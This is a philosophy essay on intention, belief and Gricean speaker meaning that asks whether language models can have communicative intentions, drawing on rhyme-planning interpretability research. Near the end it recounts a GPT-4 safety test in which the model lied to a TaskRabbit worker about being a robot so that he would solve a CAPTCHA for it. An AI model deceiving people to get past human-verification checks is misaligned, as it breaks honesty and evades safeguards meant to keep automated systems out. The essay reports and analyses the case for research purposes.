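In his lecture notes, Holton suggests a compromise in which a full intention requires a full belief and a partial intention goes with a partial belief. Someone who fully believes each of two things should normally believe that both are true, though philosophers dispute whether this always holds. But someone who thinks each is only fairly likely need not think it likely that both are true. Partial intentions could work the same way. After his train is cancelled, Ned might partly intend to take the bus and partly intend to get a lift from a neighbour, knowing that he will not do both. This isn't irrational if each plan is a fallback for the other. Holton's account fits Ned better than the man with the bills, who has no second plan and no doubt about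 what he means to do.

### Are there good arguments for the belief condition?

If intending to do something does not require believing that one will do it, then Harman, Setiya and Marušić have no belief to justify. Levy examines three common arguments for the requirement and finds none convincing.

Cognitivists argue from the fact that people use the same words to express intentions and beliefs. "I am going to tell him" can express either, and they infer that whoever expresses the intention also has the belief. Levy replies that the sentence might voice an intention much as a groan voices pain, without asserting anything. Even if it is an assertion, Davidson may be right that the belief is implied by saying the sentence, not by having the intention. Levy tests this with a variation on G. E. Moore's example "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", which is as absurd to think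 as it is to say. "I am going to climb this mountain, but I don't believe I will" is also odd to say, but it is not clearly absurd for a climber to decide to go for the summit without being convinced that she will reach it.

Another argument is that people plan around their intentions. Velleman asked why anyone should count on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he himself had no view on whether he would be there. Levy answers that Velleman's telling other people he is going, rather than his intending to go, gives them grounds for their plans. Velleman can make his own tentative plans as long as he thinks there is a reasonable chance that he will be there. This works less well for firm plans. When Petra books a bicycle tour of Versailles that she cannot cancel, she seems to be relying on more than a reasonable chance of being in Paris, though she might just think the risk is worth taking.

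The last argument is that the belief condition explains how people know without observation what they are doing. Levy objects that it explains too much, since it would also give them knowledge of what they are going to do. A person who absent-mindedly reaches for a camomile teabag can still know that she is making breakfast tea, because she will swap the bags when she notices. Her belief about what she will do next month has no comparable safeguard, because she may forget or change her mind.

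Levy concludes that we should suspend judgement on the belief condition. He thinks intending might require something weaker, such as believing that one can do the thing or not believing that one won't. The man with the bills and the smoker meet both conditions. Together with Daniel's cancelled trips, their cases favour Bratman and Paul, who can treat confidence about one's future actions as an ordinary belief that needs ordinary evidence. Mara may base her belief that she will tell Ned on her intention and her good record, and she could still intend to tell him if her record were poor.

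### Conditions on someone who intends to act

| View | Must she believe that she will act? | What may the belief rest on? | Know-how or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grice | Yes, in the strict sense of "intend" | An inference from her willing the action, her abilities and her circumstances | Her ability to act is a premise of the inference |
| Harman and Velleman | Yes; for Velleman the intention is the belief | No prior evidence, if she knows that the belief will be true and well supported once she forms it | She must know that her intention will be effective |
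| Setiya | Yes, or she must at least be more confident than she would otherwise be | No prior evidence, if she knows how to act | Know-how |
| Marušić and Schwenkler | Yes; the intention is the belief, and both can be partial | Practical reasoning that shows the action to be worthwhile | The action must be up to her |
| Paul | No | An inference from her intention, unless she has evidence that she will fail | None for intending; doubts about ability, circumstances or willpower can block the inference |
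| Bratman | No | Intending sets no special rule | None beyond planning consistently and taking the means she knows to be necessary |
| Holton | Fully for a full intention, partly for a partial one | He proposes no special basis | None |
| Levy | Nobody has shown that she must | He proposes no special basis | Perhaps a belief that she can act |

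## What a speaker intends, and whether she must expect to be believed

Mara has good reason to expect that she will speak to Ned, because speaking is largely up to her and she has a record of doing what she decides. But she doesn't have the same control over whether he believes her, which matters because, in Grice's account of meaning, a speaker who means something intends a response in somebody else.

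### A photograph and a drawing

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, separates two uses of the verb "mean". If a child's spots mean measles, the child has measles. But when three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, it may still have empty seats, because the conductor can make a mistake. Grice called the second kind of meaning "non-natural" and tried to explain it by what a particular person means on a particular occasion, which later writers call speaker meaning. For statements, his account says that a speaker means that p by an utterance if and only if, for some hearer, she intends:

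1. that he believe that p;
2. that he recognise that she intends this;
3. that he believe that p at least partly because he recognises it.

Grice added the second clause to exclude cases like that of a man who leaves somebody else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder. The man wants the detective to suspect its owner, but he does not mean anything by leaving it there, and his plan depends on the detective not recognising his intention. The third clause excludes cases like that of Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants this, but seeing the head is enough to convince her. In Grice's view, Herod openly lets her know that John is dead without telling her.

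In Grice's main illustration, someone shows a jealous husband a photograph of his wife with another man, who is being much too familiar with her. The husband would have become suspicious even if he had found the photograph lying in his room, so it hardly matters whether he recognises why he is being shown it. If the informer draws the scene instead, the husband will infer something from the picture only if he thinks the informer is trying to tell him something and isn't just doodling, because anyone can draw such a picture. Grice concludes that the informer means something by the drawing but not by the photograph. When Mara turns her screen so that Ned can read the control room's message, it is much like showing the photograph, whereas telling him that the train is cancelled is like showing the drawing.

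Grice also restricted which responses a speaker may intend. He imagined a person who blushes whenever he hears a special grunt and recognises that the grunter wants him to blush. Grice did not think the grunt means anything, because the hearer cannot control his blushing. The hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention must give him a reason to respond, as it does when he believes someone, and he must be able not to respond.

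### Strawson's staged evidence

P. F. Strawson argued in "Intention and Convention in Speech Acts" (1964) that a person can satisfy all three clauses without communicating in the ordinary sense. In a version of his example of staged evidence, Mara wants Ned to believe that the 9:15 is cancelled, so she crosses it out in pencil on the timetable by her window. She knows that Ned is watching from the waiting room, but he doesn't know that she knows. He can tell that a pencil mark is not an official notice, but he reasons that Mara wants him to think the train is cancelled, and that she would not want this unless it were true. She intended him to reason this way, so she meets all three clauses. Yet she has not told him anything, because she has let him think that she doesn't know he is watching.

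Strawson proposed a fourth clause, which requires the speaker also to intend the hearer to recognise that she wants him to recognise her intention. Mara does not meet it, since she wants Ned to think she does not know he is watching. Stephen Schiffer replied in 1972 with further deceptions. In one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Grice tells it, Alice wants Bob to leave the room, so she sings "Moon Over Miami" in a raucous voice. She wants him to leave because he sees that she wants him to, but she also wants him to think she is relying on the noise. A clause requiring her to be open about the first intention excludes this case. A few days later she sings "Tipperary", having arranged for a friend to warn Bob about the trick. He now sees what she really intends and thinks she is hiding it, though she wanted him to see it. Schiffer thought someone could always devise another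 deception one level up, so the analysis would never be complete.

In "Utterer's Meaning and Intentions" (1969), Grice considered two ways of stopping this regress. He suggested that counterexamples would eventually need intentions too complicated for anyone to have. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* points out, this suggestion leaves the limit unspecified and makes the nature of communication depend on how clever people are. Grice preferred to rule out hidden intentions altogether. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish wondered why an account of communication should exclude such complicated deceptions but allow lies. One answer is that a liar is open about what she is telling her hearer, whereas Mara, with her pencil, conceals that she is trying to tell Ned anything.

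Schiffer's own solution was to require mutual knowledge. Two people who face each other across a table with a candle on it each know that the candle is there, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on. This seems to require infinitely many pieces of knowledge, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough that both people learn about the candle in a certain way and, by learning about it in that way, know that both have done so. They can then work out as many levels as they need. When Mara answers Ned at the window, both know in this way what she is trying to do.

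Adding clauses also makes the belief condition harder to satisfy, a difficulty that neither Grice nor Schiffer raises in this form. Suppose that each clause requires the hearer to recognise one more thing, and that the speaker thinks he has a 95% chance of recognising it if he has recognised everything before it. With five clauses, the chance that he recognises them all is about 77% (0.95⁵). With fourteen it is about 49%, so a speaker who had to intend all fourteen would be more likely to fail than to succeed. A ban on hidden intentions avoids this difficulty, because it only requires the speaker to lack certain intentions. Cognitivists therefore have another reason to prefer it.

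### A 30% chance of belief

Mara sent Ned to the wrong platform last week, and she knows he has not forgotten. When she tells him that the 9:15 is cancelled, she thinks there is a 95% chance he will understand her but only a 30% chance he will believe her.

Grice's first clause requires her to intend that Ned believe her. But in the strict sense of "intend" that Grice set out in 1971, she intends this only if she is sure that he will, and she thinks he probably won't. If both accounts are right, she means nothing by her sentence. This can't be correct, since she does mean that the train is cancelled, and Ned doubts her because he knows that this is what she means. The argument does not use Grice's complaint about licensed wishful thinking, so it applies to anyone who accepts both his three clauses and the belief condition.

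The third clause lowers Mara's chances further. Suppose the 30% chance that Ned will believe the train is cancelled includes a 10% chance that he will believe it only because he glances at the departure board. That leaves a 20% chance that he will believe it partly because he recognises what Mara intends.

Grice set a weaker condition in his 1957 paper *Meaning*, where he says that a speaker assumes "there is some chance" that recognition of her intention will help to produce the belief. A 30% chance satisfies this. Devitt (2020), in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, collects several such remarks from Grice and his followers. One, from Grice's 1969 paper, is that people cannot in general intend a result if they know there is no likelihood of achieving it. Devitt does not discuss a speaker whose hearer doubts her, but the remarks he collects imply that she is a problem for Grice's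 account of meaning only under the much stronger condition of 1971.

Dora expects disbelief even more strongly than Mara does. She is a former guard with a conviction for perjury, and she testifies at a trial that the signal was red. Her lawyer has warned her that juries don't believe perjurers, and she puts her chance of being believed at 5%. She testifies because what she says is true and she wants it on the record. If she had made the story up, she could not plausibly defend herself against a second perjury charge by saying that she never expected anyone to believe her.

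A castaway, Owen, writes a note saying that he is alive and giving the position of his island, and seals it in a bottle. He thinks there is one chance in a thousand that anyone will find it. A finder would have a 95% chance of understanding the note and a 90% chance of believing it. Owen's overall chance is therefore 0.095% of being understood and 0.09% of being believed, so he can expect neither.

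### Humpty Dumpty and flying by flapping one's arms

These cases might suggest that an intention requires no expectation at all. The usual objection is the example of Humpty Dumpty in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who says to Alice, "There's glory for you", and then explains that he meant "there's a nice knock-down argument for you". If what a speaker means depends only on what she intends, it is hard to see why he is wrong.

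Keith Donnellan argued that a speaker can use a phrase such as "the man drinking a martini" to refer to the person she has in mind, even if the description does not fit him. Alfred MacKay objected in 1968 that a speaker could then refer to a book on the table as "the rock". *This and That* (Michaelson 2013) quotes the start of Donnellan's answer, that intentions are "essentially connected with expectations". Donnellan thought that someone asked to flap his arms with the intention of flying can flap them, but can't do it with that intention unless he has some expectation of taking off. By the same reasoning, Humpty Dumpty can't intend Alice to understand him, because he has no reason to expect that she will.

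The Open University's *The Humpty objection* defends Grice in the same way, but at one point it requires an agent to expect "some chance" of success, and at another to expect to succeed. The difference doesn't matter for Humpty Dumpty, who meets neither requirement, but it matters for Dora, who has some chance of convincing the jury but doesn't expect to.

Humpty Dumpty and Dora also fail in different ways, since Alice cannot tell what he means, while the jurors understand Dora but reject what she says. To exclude Humpty Dumpty, we need only require that a speaker have some expectation of being understood. The Open University course requires her to expect to communicate successfully, which in Grice's analysis includes changing the hearer's beliefs, but the Humpty Dumpty example does not support this stronger requirement.

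Devitt would drop even the weaker requirement. He describes a shipwrecked swimmer who believes she has no chance of reaching the shore. She knows she has been wrong before, and with her life at stake it is rational for her to intend to reach it in case she is wrong now. According to Devitt, Donnellan himself noted in 1968 that people in such danger may try almost anything. Devitt thinks it is enough to say that the less people expect to succeed at something, the less likely they are to intend it. This makes it unlikely that Humpty Dumpty intended what he claims, but if he did, an account based only on his intentions would still imply that he meant it. Michaelson, who writes about names and words like "that", looks for the limit on what speakers can mean in the conventions for using particular words. These would exclude Humpty Dumpty's use of "glory" whatever he expected.

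### Responses other than belief

Grice had other reasons for changing the response that a speaker must intend. His 1969 paper includes several speakers who mean something without trying to get anyone to start believing it. A student answers "1815" to an examiner who already knows the date of the battle of Waterloo. A boy whose mother has told him it is no use denying that he broke the window admits that he did. A man supplies the name "Rose" to a friend who knows it but cannot recall it. In another case, a speaker who knows that his hearer thinks him almost always wrong says, "My mother thinks very highly of you," so that the hearer will conclude that she has a low opinion of him. Grice was somewhat inclined to say that the speaker still meant that his mother thinks very highly of the hearer.

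Grice's main revision, introduced in 1968, was that the speaker intends the hearer to think that she believes what she says. She will often also want him to believe it himself, but this is a further aim. Suppose the 70% chance that Ned won't believe Mara consists of a 45% chance that he will think she has honestly misread the message, a 20% chance that he will think she is lying to get rid of him, and a 5% chance that he won't understand her. There is then a 75% chance (30 + 45) that he will think she believes what she says. This is better than 30%, but still well short of certainty. The revision doesn't help Dora at all, because the jurors will think she is lying.

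John Searle proposed in *Speech Acts* (1969) that a speaker aims to be understood. Mara has a 95% chance of being understood and Dora a higher one, so both seem to satisfy the belief condition, unless being sure requires even more. But the proposal may be circular. To understand Mara is to grasp what she means, and if meaning something is just intending one's hearer to understand it, the proposal doesn't explain what Ned is supposed to grasp. A supporter could reply that Ned must grasp that Mara is putting forward as true the claim that the train is cancelled. The supporter would then need to explain what putting something forward as true is, without mentioning Ned's understanding.

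The proposal also seems to leave out what Mara is trying to do. If Ned said, "I understand that you're telling me it's cancelled, but I'm going to the platform," she would not think she had finished, and would tell him how she knew. Other speakers do not aim to be understood. Devitt describes witty people who are bored by small talk and would be happier if their hearers missed the point.

Owen is a harder case because he expects nobody to read his note. Grice handled speakers who have no audience by appealing to possible audiences. On this approach, Owen intends his note to be such that any suitable reader would understand and believe it, and he can be 90% confident that a given finder would do both. Dora cannot expect this of the jury, but she might expect it of a historian who reads the transcript in fifty years without knowing of her conviction.

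### Offering a reason, or trying

Perhaps a speaker needs to intend only to offer her hearer a reason to believe. Before he goes to the window, Ned thinks there is a 10% chance that his train is cancelled. He thinks that Mara would tell him it was cancelled 90% of the time if it were and, since she is careless, 30% of the time if it weren't. After she speaks, his confidence should be:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25, or 25%.

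He still does not believe that the train is cancelled, but checking the board is now much more sensible. Mara can reasonably expect this effect, although she does not expect him to believe her.

Dora may not even have this effect, because if the jurors think she would say the signal was red whether or not it was, her words should not change their confidence. She can still intend to give them her word, though they may refuse it, and on Moran's assurance view this offers them a different kind of reason. So a cognitivist who gives this answer for the most distrusted witnesses is also relying on the assurance view.

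A cognitivist may also say that Mara intends only to try to convince Ned. It seemed wrong to say that Bratman's forgetful cyclist intended only to try to stop at the bookstore, because nothing stood in his way. But Ned's distrust is an obstacle, and Mara can be almost certain that she will try to overcome it. It is hard to say, though, what trying to convince him involves. If it means speaking with the intention of convincing him, Mara cannot try, because she does not meet the belief condition. If it only means speaking in the hope of convincing him, too much counts as trying. Humpty Dumpty would be trying to tell Alice about the knock-down argument if he merely hoped that she would somehow hit on it. A cognitivist therefore needs something between hoping and intending in Grice's strict sense.

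Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, in effect describes such a state. Someone intends to beat a much better chess player. He thinks he will probably lose, but winning would be worth so much to him that it makes sense to try. He stays settled on the aim of winning, looks for moves that would help and avoids plans that would interfere. Mara's position is similar. Telling Ned takes her five seconds, and if he believes her she will save him an hour on the platform, so even at 30% the expected saving is 18 minutes. She looks at him seriously, tells him where she got the news and does not spoil it with a joke. Núñez argues that this state does everything an intention does. If cognitivists want to reserve "intention" for cases in which the agent also believes she will succeed, he is willing to call it a "practical commitment". Someone who wants to keep both Grice's three clauses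 and the belief condition could rewrite the clauses in terms of practical commitments, but she would then be conceding that the belief condition plays no part in explaining what speakers mean.

Dropping the belief condition does not help with speakers who aren't trying to convince anyone. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a station employee reads out the departures because it is her job and does not care whether passengers believe her. Schiffer would say that she means something only in a derivative sense, but William Alston doubted that this could account for all such examples. Devitt holds that she means that the train leaves at four by expressing that thought, which people can do without intending to communicate it. He says little about what expressing a thought is and leaves the question to psychologists. His view also needs something more to explain what Dora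 does in court that Ida did not do in her diary.

### Can one person intend that another believe her?

A separate worry about Grice's first clause would remain even if Ned were certain to believe Mara. Many philosophers think that people can intend only what is up to them, and Ned's beliefs are not up to Mara.

Núñez examines three versions of this idea. According to the strictest, a person can intend only her own actions. He replies with the example of a general who in the morning orders his troops to march south the next day and is certain they will obey. By the afternoon he has nothing more to do. If he had intended only to do something that would make them march, he would have no intention left. Yet if his lieutenant asks what he intends, he will say he intends the troops to march south. It would also be irrational for him to plan to cut off their provisions if he believed this would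 keep them from marching.

On a less strict version, a person can intend only what she believes she can control, meaning that it would happen at least partly because she intended it. Núñez thinks the chess player shows that this is wrong even for one's own actions. The third version, which Velleman defends, is that an intention must settle the matter it concerns. Núñez answers that an intention settles the practical question of what to aim at and can leave open what will happen. But he accepts that you can't intend it to be sunny if you believe that nothing you do could affect the chance of sunshine. Mara meets this condition, since she thinks Ned is more likely to believe that his train is cancelled if she tells him than if she says nothing.

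Núñez mentions Grice's theory only as a source of examples, but these arguments affect it more deeply than that suggests. Grice requires the intended response to be one that the hearer controls and can refuse to give. If a speaker could intend only what she controlled, it would be almost impossible for her to have the kind of intention Grice describes. So anyone who thinks people sometimes have such intentions has to reject the strict versions of this limit on intention, whatever they think of the belief condition.

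The general's case also separates the two worries. He is certain that his troops will march, so he can intend this even if intending requires belief. Mara could likewise intend a trusting passenger to believe her. Any difficulty with intending Ned to believe her would come from the 30%, not from his making up his own mind.

### Which theories let Dora testify

The table applies these views to Dora and Owen. None of the philosophers goes through the combinations this way, so the verdicts are inferences from their theories. "Yes" means the speaker can have the intention she needs in order to mean what she says. The last column assumes that she does not think success is impossible.

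| What a speaker must intend | Dora, with the belief condition | Owen, with the belief condition | Either, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a hearer believe her | No | No | Yes |
| That a hearer think she believes what she says | No | No | Yes |
| That a hearer understand her | Yes | No | Yes |
| To offer a hearer a reason | Yes, if giving her word is enough | No, unless he can offer it to nobody in particular | Yes |
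| That any suitable reader or hearer would believe her | Only if she has someone other than the jury in mind | Yes | Yes |
| To express a thought, with or without an audience | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Meaning what she says may not be enough for Dora to testify. Graham's 1997 definition also requires her to intend that her audience believe she has the relevant competence, authority or credentials. If the jurors doubt these too, and intending requires belief, she fails to testify even if a theory in the lower rows allows her to mean what she says. Without the belief condition, she can satisfy Graham's clause by trying to persuade them that she was standing beside the signal. Hinchman's account of telling is easier for her to satisfy, because the jurors can recognise that she is offering them a reason and still reject it.

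Dora clearly testifies, so these cases give us more reason to think that people can intend what they do not expect to achieve. A cognitivist can still account for her testimony by saying that speakers aim to be understood, but he then needs a different account of Owen's note, based on Grice's possible readers or Devitt's expressed thoughts.

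## Do language models have intentions to communicate?

If people like Dora can intend something without expecting to achieve it, a chatbot that answers Ned would not have to expect him to believe it. On many accounts of testimony, though, it would still have to intend to convey something to him, or at least to express something. Some philosophers go further and argue that the chatbot's sentence does not even mean that the train is cancelled unless there are intentions behind it.

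### An argument that the chatbot's words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what language models produce has no meaning. They reason that what an expression means on a particular occasion depends on certain intentions and other attitudes of whoever produces it, and that language models cannot plausibly have these attitudes.

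Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," because she thinks she has seen the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that Sita's statement was false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, although nobody around her would have understood it that way. The meaning of other words also depends on the occasion. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall only if the speaker is comparing him with children his age.

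Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this problem affects all sentences, because sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and a speaker's intentions help determine which conventions she is using. If she says that something is "in the boot", for example, she may be speaking British English about a car or Canadian English about footwear. She does not have to think about conventions to have the relevant intention. It can be implicit, which means that a thought made up of the right concepts explains why she says what she does.

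Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by arguing that language models lack even implicit intentions. The software divides text into tokens according to which characters often occur together, so a token need not be a unit of meaning. "Bat" gets the same code whether it refers to an animal or sports equipment. Engineers can train the same kind of network on protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as standing for words. In another of their examples, someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers facts about the subway and expresses them, whereas a model answering the same question, they say, has stored only which tokens tend to occur together.

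The point about "bat" holds only at the start of the process. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each token begins with a generic list of numbers, which the network adjusts layer by layer to reflect the surrounding text. By the later layers, "bat" can have different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. The remaining reasons mostly concern how engineers build and train models. Inferring what a trained model lacks from those facts alone risks the Redescription Fallacy.

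Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why chatbots' sentences seem meaningful. Suppose an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita will read it as a sentence, even if she knows how it got there. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it, and they call what she reads into it "ersatz meaning". They think this pretence can be useful. If Sita asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat can, she will take "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and obviously false. She may learn something this way, although they say she does not learn it from testimony.

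The comparison with the ant overlooks that the chatbot's reply, if it depends on the control room's message, gives Ned a good reason to look for a bus, whereas the trail gives Sita no reason to look at the window. Ned can usefully pretend that a competent speaker wrote the reply because its words are connected to the facts in roughly the way a competent speaker's would be.

### Slips of the tongue and a misdirected text

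Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, share the doubts about chatbots' intentions but deny that meaning requires intentions. In one of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to her child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The nurse can fairly say that she was following the doctor's instructions. In another, someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats". He has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz. Mara likewise says something false when she means the 9:15 but says "The 9:50 is cancelled."

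On their positive account, an utterance is meaningful if it consists of conventional forms with the right causal history and fits into a conversation in the right way. They start from psychologists' models of speech, in which a concept activates several entries in a speaker's mental dictionary and the most active one shapes what she says. She does not control this process, which is why she sometimes says "bat" when she wants "racket". The word she has used is the one whose entry was selected, and the entry's history determines which word that is. "Racket" in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

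Stone and Stojnić argue that language models acquire something similar. During training, the network's numbers for "racket" move in one direction near words such as "tennis" and "serve", and in another near "din" and "banging". When the model later produces "racket", these patterns connect its output to people's past uses of the word, whereas marks that a wave leaves in the sand have no such history.

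They also think that rules of language, not speakers' intentions, determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" refers to Phil if the poke was a result of the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. They argue that these rules can override even an obvious intention. When people read "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her," they tend to think the speaker used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, although the sentence would make good sense if "her" referred to Thatcher.

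The slips are good evidence that a sentence can keep its usual meaning when the speaker intended something else. The text message is weaker evidence, because the doctor did intend to write those words to somebody. The example of Sita's bat doesn't settle the matter, because Stone and Stojnić can say that she selected the word for the animal. The two accounts are closer than they seem, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intentions and Stone and Stojnić's selected entries are both internal states that explain which words someone produces. Much of the disagreement is about whether a trained network has such states. Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić to explain, because something about the chatbot must still determine whether its sentence about Phil describes a result or a comparison.

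Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), also concludes that models' output may be meaningful without communicative intentions, though he thinks much more work is needed on words that depend on context. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Grindrod's approach does not show that a model does anything intentionally. Stone and Stojnić would agree. On their view, the sentence on Ned's screen means that the 9:15 is cancelled, but it does not follow that the chatbot means this by it.

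### The designers' intentions

Perhaps the railway or the model's developer supplies the intention. Wheeler argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that the intentions behind a model's design can give its output meaning and make it true or false. This seems natural for an electronic platform sign, since an engineer decided what it should show when a train is not running.

Stone and Stojnić accept this explanation for signs but not for chatbots, because nobody decided which words a chatbot should use to express which information. If the chatbot writes "You could take that one instead," no engineer chose which train "that one" refers to.

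Someone who appeals to designers' intentions could say that those intentions need not be so specific. Stone and Stojnić mention a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you." The message is addressed to each passing motorist, although whoever put it up has never met them. Similarly, the railway may intend passengers to read whatever its chatbot writes as ordinary British English. This intention would determine what "boot" means, but not which train "that one" refers to. It also isn't an intention to tell Ned that the 9:15 is cancelled, since everyone who set up the chatbot may be asleep when he asks.

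According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, Lederman and Mahowald also object that if designers' intentions determined whether a system's output had meaning, the same system built for another purpose might produce nothing meaningful. A laboratory might have built an identical network only to compress files. If someone typed Ned's question into it and it produced the same reply in the same way, it would be strange if that reply meant nothing.

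Steffen Koch makes a more modest proposal, which Millière and Buckner describe in their 2026 survey. Saul Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she got it from. Koch suggests that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because engineers build models to continue existing patterns of use. If he is right, this explains how a chatbot's "Robespierre" can refer to Robespierre, but it does not give the chatbot an intention to tell anyone about him.

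### What an intention to tell Ned would involve

When Mara tells Ned about his train, her intention does several things. To find a similar intention in the chatbot, researchers would need to find a state that:

- represents an outcome;
- selects words as means to that outcome;
- persists over a reply;
- leads to a different attempt if something blocks the first one;
- for Grice, represents an outcome in the hearer's mind, such as Ned's believing that the train is cancelled partly because he recognises that this is the aim.

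If a passing train drowns out Mara's words, for example, she says them again, because Ned still does not know.

Stone and Stojnić give reasons to doubt that a chatbot has communicative intentions. Developers train chatbots using scores derived from people's ratings. These scores are for pieces of text, so they need not consistently favour replies that convey any particular claim. They also reflect what the raters liked, not what the current user believes. This does not show that training never produces communicative intentions, since a network might score well partly by keeping track of what its readers know. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, but they treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate question. Having an intention would require both representations and dispositions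 to act.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The most direct evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which includes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, writes rhyming poetry. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that stand for something such as a word or a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model was writing word by word without much forethought. But they found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote any of the second line.

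They then changed the features to see whether this affected the line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes two of these tests. When the researchers suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar". When they left that feature alone and suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "habit". They could also steer the line by inserting an unrelated word, such as "green", according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*.

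The model therefore represented an outcome, a line ending in "rabbit", and this representation helped determine the six words before the rhyme. In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers gives an even shorter example. When asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers, "An astronomer." To produce "An" rather than "A", the network must already have selected a word that begins with a vowel.

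The change from "rabbit" to "habit" gives some evidence of adjustment. If the model aimed to produce a rhyme, the researchers blocked one way of doing so and the model found another. But if it aimed to end with "rabbit", they removed the aim itself. A clearer test would leave the feature alone, insert some awkward words halfway through the line, and check whether the model still ended the line with "rabbit".

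### How committed is the model to "rabbit"?

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, compares features like this with human intentions. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he describes five marks of an intention. It directs behaviour instead of describing the world. It can concern the near or distant future, and it can be detailed or abstract. It commits a person to one course of action, and it shapes her other plans.

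Besides the rhyme study, Williams considers function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues extracted from language models. If a prompt lists pairs of opposites, such as "rich, poor, young, old", and ends with "up", a model will usually answer "down". The function vector for this task is a pattern of activity that helps to produce such answers. When Todd and colleagues inserted it into a network processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare", so the pattern works rather like an instruction to give the opposite.

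Williams calls his result "mixed" in an abstract on PhilPeople. He thinks the evidence is fairly strong for planning and for outcomes at different distances and levels of detail, and weakest for commitment. A rational person may want incompatible things, but she doesn't intend them all. In the model, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" were active at the same time, and all of them influenced the line. The software then chose each token partly at random. In Williams's illustration, the model might end the line with "rabbit" only seven times out of ten.

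This comparison may be unfair to the model, because people's words compete too. In the models of speech that Stone and Stojnić describe, the concept of a dog also activates "cat" and "bone". Mara may have both "cancelled" and "not running" ready when she speaks to Ned, but she has settled that she will tell him he can't take the 9:15, whichever words she uses. So we can learn little from the rhyme study about whether a chatbot can be committed to conveying something. To find out, researchers would have to vary the wording and the obstacles and see whether the chatbot kept conveying the same information.

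### Representing what somebody else thinks

The rhyme study does not show a model meeting Grice's condition about the hearer, because a line can end in "rabbit" regardless of what a hearer thinks. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) comes closer. Someone who shares a finished project with a chatbot may want recognition or criticism. Kwon trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity, to tell which the person wanted. The probe succeeded in six models from four families. But three of the models did not act on this information by default, and would criticise the work of someone who wanted recognition.

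This suggests that models can represent what a writer is trying to do, which Grice requires of a hearer. But a speaker has to aim to change what someone else thinks. A model that can represent that Ned wants to know about his train has some of what it needs to form that aim, but it might produce the right answer without representing any effect on Ned.

An older example does seem to involve an effect on someone's mind. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a safety test in which the model could hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The model sent a worker a message asking him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. When the testers prompted the model to write out its reasoning, it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and then sent a deceptive reply.

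Millière and Buckner suggested in 2024 that this might be analogous, in a limited sense, to a communicative intention. The model seemed to form a plan to make the worker believe something false in order to get the puzzle solved. They also pointed out that the intention depended entirely on a goal that people had given the model. This dependence is a weak objection, since Mara answers passengers because the railway has told her to, and she still intends to answer them.

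More importantly, the story gives no direct evidence of what produced the lie. The model generated its reply from text that included its written reasoning, so the reasoning may well have influenced the reply. But the model might have written the same lie without it. Lindsey and colleagues have since shown how to test this kind of influence by changing a state inside the network and seeing whether the words change. However, their experiment was about a rhyme, and a similar one on deception would have to change the model's representation of the worker's beliefs.

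### Judging by behaviour

Some researchers prefer to rely on behaviour. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to settle whether the models have beliefs, desires or intentions. Ward and colleagues (2024) define an agent's intention by its reasons for choosing an action, and infer language models' intentions from their behaviour using a causal model of their decisions.

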